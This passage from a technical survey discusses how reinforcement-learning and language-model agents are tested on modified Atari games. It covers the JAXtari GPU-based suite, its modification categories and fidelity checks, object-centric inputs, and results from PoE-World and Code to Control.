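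With Kintsugi, a reader could find a rule that follows the opponent's paddle and replace it with one that follows the ball. But ordinary Pong would give the verifier no basis for accepting that edit, because both rules win there. Someone would first have to add Pong with the frozen opponent to the test tasks. Kintsugi can therefore help fix a shortcut that an altered game has exposed, but it is much less help in finding one.

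### What people have to supply

All of these methods need someone or something to identify the objects. In the OCCAM paper, Blüml and colleagues list what a full object extractor usually needs in advance, including the maximum number of objects, their categories and the properties to record. Leaving out an important property, such as the colour of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man or the direction the skier is facing in Skiing, can make a game much harder. Including too much information gives the agent more cues to misuse.

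Using a list of objects as input can introduce new weaknesses. A plain network relies on each object having a fixed place in the list. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the list without changing the game, these networks lost between 85% and 93% of their performance, even with relative positions. The transformers were unaffected because their design makes the order irrelevant.

The choice of relations matters just as much. Derstroff and colleagues chose the anchor for each game by hand and tested that choice in a simple game of tag, where the agent must catch a moving target among distractors. The transformer made 22.4 catches per game with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a distractor, fewer than the 1.8 it made with ordinary screen positions. Most of the benefit therefore came from a person knowing which object mattered.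 The experiments also assumed a perfect extractor, so they do not show how the agents would perform if objects were missed or misidentified.

Giving an agent objects complicates any comparison with agents that learn from pixels, as it did for schema networks in Breakout. When an object-based agent passes a test on an altered game, its success is partly due to the people who chose what information it would receive.

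Kintsugi hands some of this work to a language model, but its developers still supply a reliable description of the objects and a set of basic skills. Some language models also need more guidance than others. With GPT-5.5 as the editor, 13 rules were enough for ALFWorld. The older GPT-4o kept proposing malformed or overly narrow rules until Cao and colleagues explicitly described the task types and the high-level plans it could use. With this help, ten edits were enough to solve all 134 tasks.

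## JAXtari, a rebuilt suite that runs on graphics processors

Many tests on altered Atari games lack a useful control, an agent trained on the altered version, partly because training one usually takes hours or days. JAXtari, which Delfosse and colleagues released in October 2026, reduces this to about half an hour. It is a rewrite of 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs for graphics processors, and includes more than 250 ready-made modifications.

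### A game as a pure function

An emulator stores the game's state internally and changes it with every action. In JAXtari, the calling program holds the state and passes it to the game at each step:

$$(o_{t+1},\,s_{t+1},\,r_{t+1},\,d_{t+1})=f(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $o$ the observation and $r$ the reward, and $d$ indicates whether the episode has ended. The function $f$ is pure, meaning its result depends only on its inputs and it changes nothing else. This holds even for chance events, because the game derives its random numbers from an explicit key.

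JAX can turn a pure function for one game into a function for thousands of games, each with its own state and action. The graphics processor runs them all in parallel. It also runs the agent's network, so the screens don't have to be copied between processors. That copying slows down training with an emulator.

The design also suits counterfactual tests like Toybox's, because a researcher can run the agent from the original state and from an edited copy with the same random key. If the agent always takes its preferred action, any difference between the two runs comes from the edit. This is less noisy than comparing separate sets of trials, although the same random numbers may affect different events once the two games diverge.

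*Basic Usage*, in the project's documentation (which spells the name "JAXAtari"), shows how to give an agent pixels, objects or both. Researchers can therefore compare pixel-based and object-based agents on the same altered game.

### Training times

EnvPool and ALE-VectorEnv, the two fast alternatives in the comparison, run many emulated games in parallel on the computer's main processor. Their speed depends on how many threads the processor can run, which was 256 on the test machine. JAXtari does not have this limit, and Delfosse and colleagues kept adding copies of the game until the machine ran out of memory or they reached about 65,000 copies.

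They then trained PPO agents on 15 games for 100 million steps, using one A100 graphics processor:

| | From pixels | From objects |
|---|---|---|
| Games running in parallel | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Average training time | 32 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Longest training time | under 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Average steps per second | about 52,000 | about 208,000 |

The last row is calculated from the average times, which include both training the agents and compiling the game. Each step lasts four frames, so these agents trained on 400 million frames, twice the usual amount.

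At this speed, training controls is practical. JAXtari has 25 modifications of Kangaroo, and training three agents on each would take about 40 hours from pixels or 10 from objects. But a control can still fail for other reasons. PPO never learned HackAtari's version of Kangaroo without dangers, where rewards are hard to find, and faster training only gives it more chances to find a reward.

In many games, learning levelled off well before 100 million steps. Seaquest was an exception. After 43 minutes of training, PPO scored over 150,000 points before reaching the limit on game length.

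### Two ways to modify a game

An internal modification replaces part of the game before JAX compiles it, so it becomes part of $f$. A post-step modification leaves $f$ alone and edits the state that it returns:

$$s_{t+1}=m\big(s_t,\,f_s(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

where $f_s$ is the next state under the original rules and $m$ is the edit.

Delfosse and colleagues show how to remove the monkeys from Kangaroo in both ways. The internal version replaces the routine that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing and awards no points. The post-step version lets the original routine run, then resets the monkeys' status, positions and throwing timers after every step. Post-step edits don't require rewriting the game's routines, but they can't prevent events during the step, such as a collision.

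HackAtari can remove the monkeys too, but it cannot move the ladders, because their positions are not in the console's working memory. In JAXtari, a researcher can change these positions in the source code. Ready-made modifications move all the ladders to the centre, mirror their positions or add a fourth ladder to each level.

Moving the ladders tests whether an agent looks for a ladder or walks to where one used to be. Unlike removing the monkeys, this change leaves the agent's main source of points in place. But the score could be a poor measure, because an agent that stays on the first floor and punches monkeys would score about the same wherever the ladders were. The test therefore needs either an agent that already climbs or a measure of how high the agent gets.

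Some modifications change more than one thing, such as one that replaces Kangaroo's coconuts with larger fireballs. If the agent gets hit more often, it may have failed to recognise the fireballs, or it may have dodged by the usual distance, which is no longer enough. Testing the new picture and the new size separately would show which.

The collection is also uneven, and 22 of the 45 games, including Amidar, Asterix and River Raid, have no modifications yet. Space Invaders has a separate modification for removing each shield, so researchers could repeat Toybox's shield test. Breakout has eight modifications, but none removes bricks, so repeating the last-brick or tunnel test would require writing a new one. JAXtari also leaves out Atari's own game modes and difficulty settings.

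Researchers can also vary a game during training. For example, some of the parallel copies of Pong could have an opponent that moves at random, which would discourage the agent from using the opponent's paddle as a shortcut.

### How closely the games match the originals

Delfosse and colleagues checked the rewritten games in four stages:

1. A language model writes a specification of each game from the Farama Foundation's documentation and AtariAge's copies of the manuals. It covers the controls, rules, scoring and end of the game.
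2. A second language model looks for each specified rule in the code, then looks for anything in the code that the specification doesn't mention.
3. People review both sets of results. For undocumented behaviour, they play the original and the rewritten game side by side.
4. PPO agents train on both versions with the same settings, and the researchers compare their learning curves. They did this for 15 games.

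Frostbite is an example of the third stage. The player can press a button to reverse the row of ice they are standing on, which normally removes one block from the igloo. In the rewritten game, reversing removed no blocks once the igloo was complete. The audit flagged this because it was not in the documentation, but a human tester found the same behavior in the original game.

The two audits cannot detect a rule that is missing from both the documentation and the code. Atari's manuals are unreliable, so this is a real risk. Such an omission would be discovered only if a tester happened to notice it or it affected the learning curves.

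Delfosse and colleagues aim for learning-task parity, meaning that the rewritten game should be an equivalent challenge for a learning algorithm. An agent should improve at a similar rate and reach a similar score in both versions. They give up exact equivalence because JAXtari generates random numbers and calculates positions differently from the original. They write in one passage that their checks guarantee parity, but elsewhere they acknowledge that timing, collisions and rare situations may still differ. The second description is more accurate, since similar learning curves can't rule out differences that seldom affect the score.

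JAXtari's learning curves, like Toybox's, cover only the unaltered games. Researchers could check whether scores fall by similar amounts in HackAtari and JAXtari when both have the same modification, such as the frozen opponent in Pong.

Graphics are another possible source of differences. JAXtari does not distribute Atari's graphics, so users without a licence for the originals can use plain coloured rectangles. The rules stay the same, but a pixel-based agent trained on rectangles learns from quite different images. Its reaction to a new colour, for instance, may be a poor guide to how an agent trained on the original graphics would react.

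### Scores on the modified games

To test robustness, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the unmodified games, with three seeds per game, then ran each agent ten times on each modification without further training. They report interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals and use the same relative measure of performance change as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

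The agents scored lower on most of the modifications, including simplifications, but higher on some. In several games, the pixel-based agents failed when only the images changed. This matches the earlier results from HackAtari, even though the two suites' games have entirely different code.

An agent can score higher without understanding the modified game. One Breakout modification makes the paddle much wider, which would return more balls even if the agent moved exactly as before. To show that an agent had adapted, a researcher would need to find a change in its behaviour as well as its score.

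Delfosse and colleagues also report the absolute change, which ignores whether a score rose or fell. It stayed well above zero, which they take as evidence of consistent collapses. But if one score fell by 50% and another rose by 50%, the average absolute change would be 50% and the average signed change would be 0, although only one score collapsed. The absolute change therefore shows how strongly the agents react to modifications, while the signed change provides the evidence that they usually get worse.

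### When a modification changes the goal

Delfosse and colleagues warn that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation, because some change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. They recommend reporting five categories separately. Examples from their list show why a drop in score would mean something different in each:

| Category | Example | Possible reason for a lower score |
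|---|---|---|
| Visual shift | Freeway's cars become bicycles | The agent relied on how the cars looked |
| Dynamics shift | Breakout's ball drifts to the right | The agent expects the ball to fly straight |
| Reward shift | Punching monkeys in Kangaroo costs points | The same behaviour now earns less |
| Simplification | Oxygen never runs out in Seaquest | The agent relied on something that the change removed |
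| Harder variant | Beam Rider's enemies move twice as fast | The game is harder for any player |

As with HackAtari, reward shifts don't suit zero-shot tests, because a trained agent can't discover that it should no longer punch monkeys. Including these changes in an average would make agents look more fragile than they are.

Some rule changes are just as hard to detect. In one version of Kangaroo, touching the bell kills the player. Unless the bell also looks different, a person would probably touch it at least once too. A separate JAXtari modification replaces the bell with a danger sign, and combining the two would make the test fairer for people. An agent trained only on the original game would still not have learned what the sign means.

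The categories overlap because the first three describe what changes and the last two describe how difficult the result is. Holding the ice still in Frostbite, for example, is both a dynamics shift and a simplification. Delfosse and colleagues partly deal with this by labelling each modification with its type and its expected effect. The expected effect is a prediction until people play the modified game or agents train on it.

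### Language models as players

A PPO agent starts training with no information about what a ladder or a monkey is. Delfosse and colleagues suggest using JAXtari to test whether agents built on language models, which have much more background knowledge, handle altered games better. So far, researchers have tested such agents almost entirely on the unaltered games.

*Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to have vision-language models, which take images and text, choose joystick moves directly. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reuses the seven games from *Atari-GPT* and describes the procedure, in which the model receives the current frame, the previous two frames and its responses to them, and each action lasts eight frames. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o identified from the screen that it should fetch the key in Montezuma's Revenge, but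 it consistently failed to carry out the moves.

Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between seeing and acting in a larger test, *AtariBench*. They gave models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 seconds of play in each of 20 ordinary games, pausing the game while waiting for each response. Specialised PPO agents, available for 16 of the games, ranked first in 14. In separate multiple-choice questions, the models correctly answered 61% to 100% of those about what was on the screen, but only 47% to 74% of those about how things were moving. Newer models have come out, so these figures may understate what language models can do now.

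Such models might react to simplifications differently from PPO or DQN. In one Freeway game, GPT-5.4 described a car as still to the right of the chicken after it had passed, probably because the model relied on an earlier frame. If the cars stood still, old frames would remain accurate, and the model might do better in the version where most of the trained agents failed. Researchers could also make the comparison with people fairer by giving a language model the same written instructions as the human players received, which is impossible with an ordinary PPO agent.

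### Programs that model the game

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, report what appears to be the only published test of language-model agents on altered Atari games. Their language model does not choose moves. It writes hundreds of short programs, called experts, each of which predicts one aspect of the game, such as that the player dies on touching a skull. The system combines them into a single prediction:

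$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t})\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o$ is a list of objects and $p_i$ is the prediction of expert $i$. The weight $\theta_i$ is higher for experts that fit the recorded play well, and the system discards experts with very low weights. A planner then searches the predicted futures for actions that lead to a reward.

This approach resembles the schema networks that Vicarious tested on Breakout, but it uses Python programs instead of simple logical rules. Both depend on object input. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct OCAtari's object detection by hand for each game, so they used only two.

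They altered Pong to have three balls and three opponents, and gave Montezuma's Revenge a new layout with more ladders and enemies. The system learned its first experts from a short recording of the ordinary game and got no recording of the altered one. The table also includes WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one program for the whole game:

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
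|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each move | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World's score hardly changed in altered Pong, but it was losing heavily in both versions, so its score had little room to fall. The language model that chose each move directly did no better than random play in either version, so its robustness can't be judged from this result.

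The results for Montezuma's Revenge are stronger evidence. A score of 100 means the agent collected the key, and PoE-World was the only system that did so in either version. Its planner succeeded in five of nine attempts on the original layout and four of nine on the new one. The experts evidently still applied when the ladders and enemies were in different places. This isn't strictly a zero-shot test, though, because the agents could train for up to 3,000 steps before the evaluation.

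### Programs that play the game

A language model can also write the policy itself, as in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) and *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026). *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to six ordinary Atari games. The language model writes a Python program that takes a list of objects and returns an action. After each game, for up to 20 games, the model reads a record of what happened and revises the program. The finished program plays without the language model.

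In Pong, an early program moved the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The language model then changed the target to

$$y_{\text{target}}=y_{\text{ball}}+5\,\Delta y_{\text{ball}}$$

where $\Delta y_{\text{ball}}$ is the change in the ball's height per time step. It also made the paddle respond to smaller distances. The score rose from −8 to 18 in the next game.

The score of 18 is the median of the best single-game scores from three runs. Picking the best of 20 games favours lucky results, and most revisions did not improve on the best earlier program. The score is still far above those of the other language-model systems in the comparison. PPO also needed much more experience than the 25,312 steps used to find this program.

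Ahmed and colleagues tested altered rules only in Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. They ran three finished programs under eight rule changes. All three survived the full 20,000 steps with stronger gravity, added drag, a narrower gap, or gravity that increased partway through. In some cases where a program failed, adjusting its numbers without rewriting the code restored full survival. This did not work when gravity was reversed, because that requires a different strategy.

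The Pong program would be a good candidate for the frozen-opponent test. Its target depends only on the ball, so freezing the opponent's paddle should not make it move to the wrong place. A reader can predict this from the formula, whereas a pixel-based PPO agent has no comparable line of code to inspect. The program could still miss if an opponent that reaches the ball late returns it at a steeper angle, as may happen.
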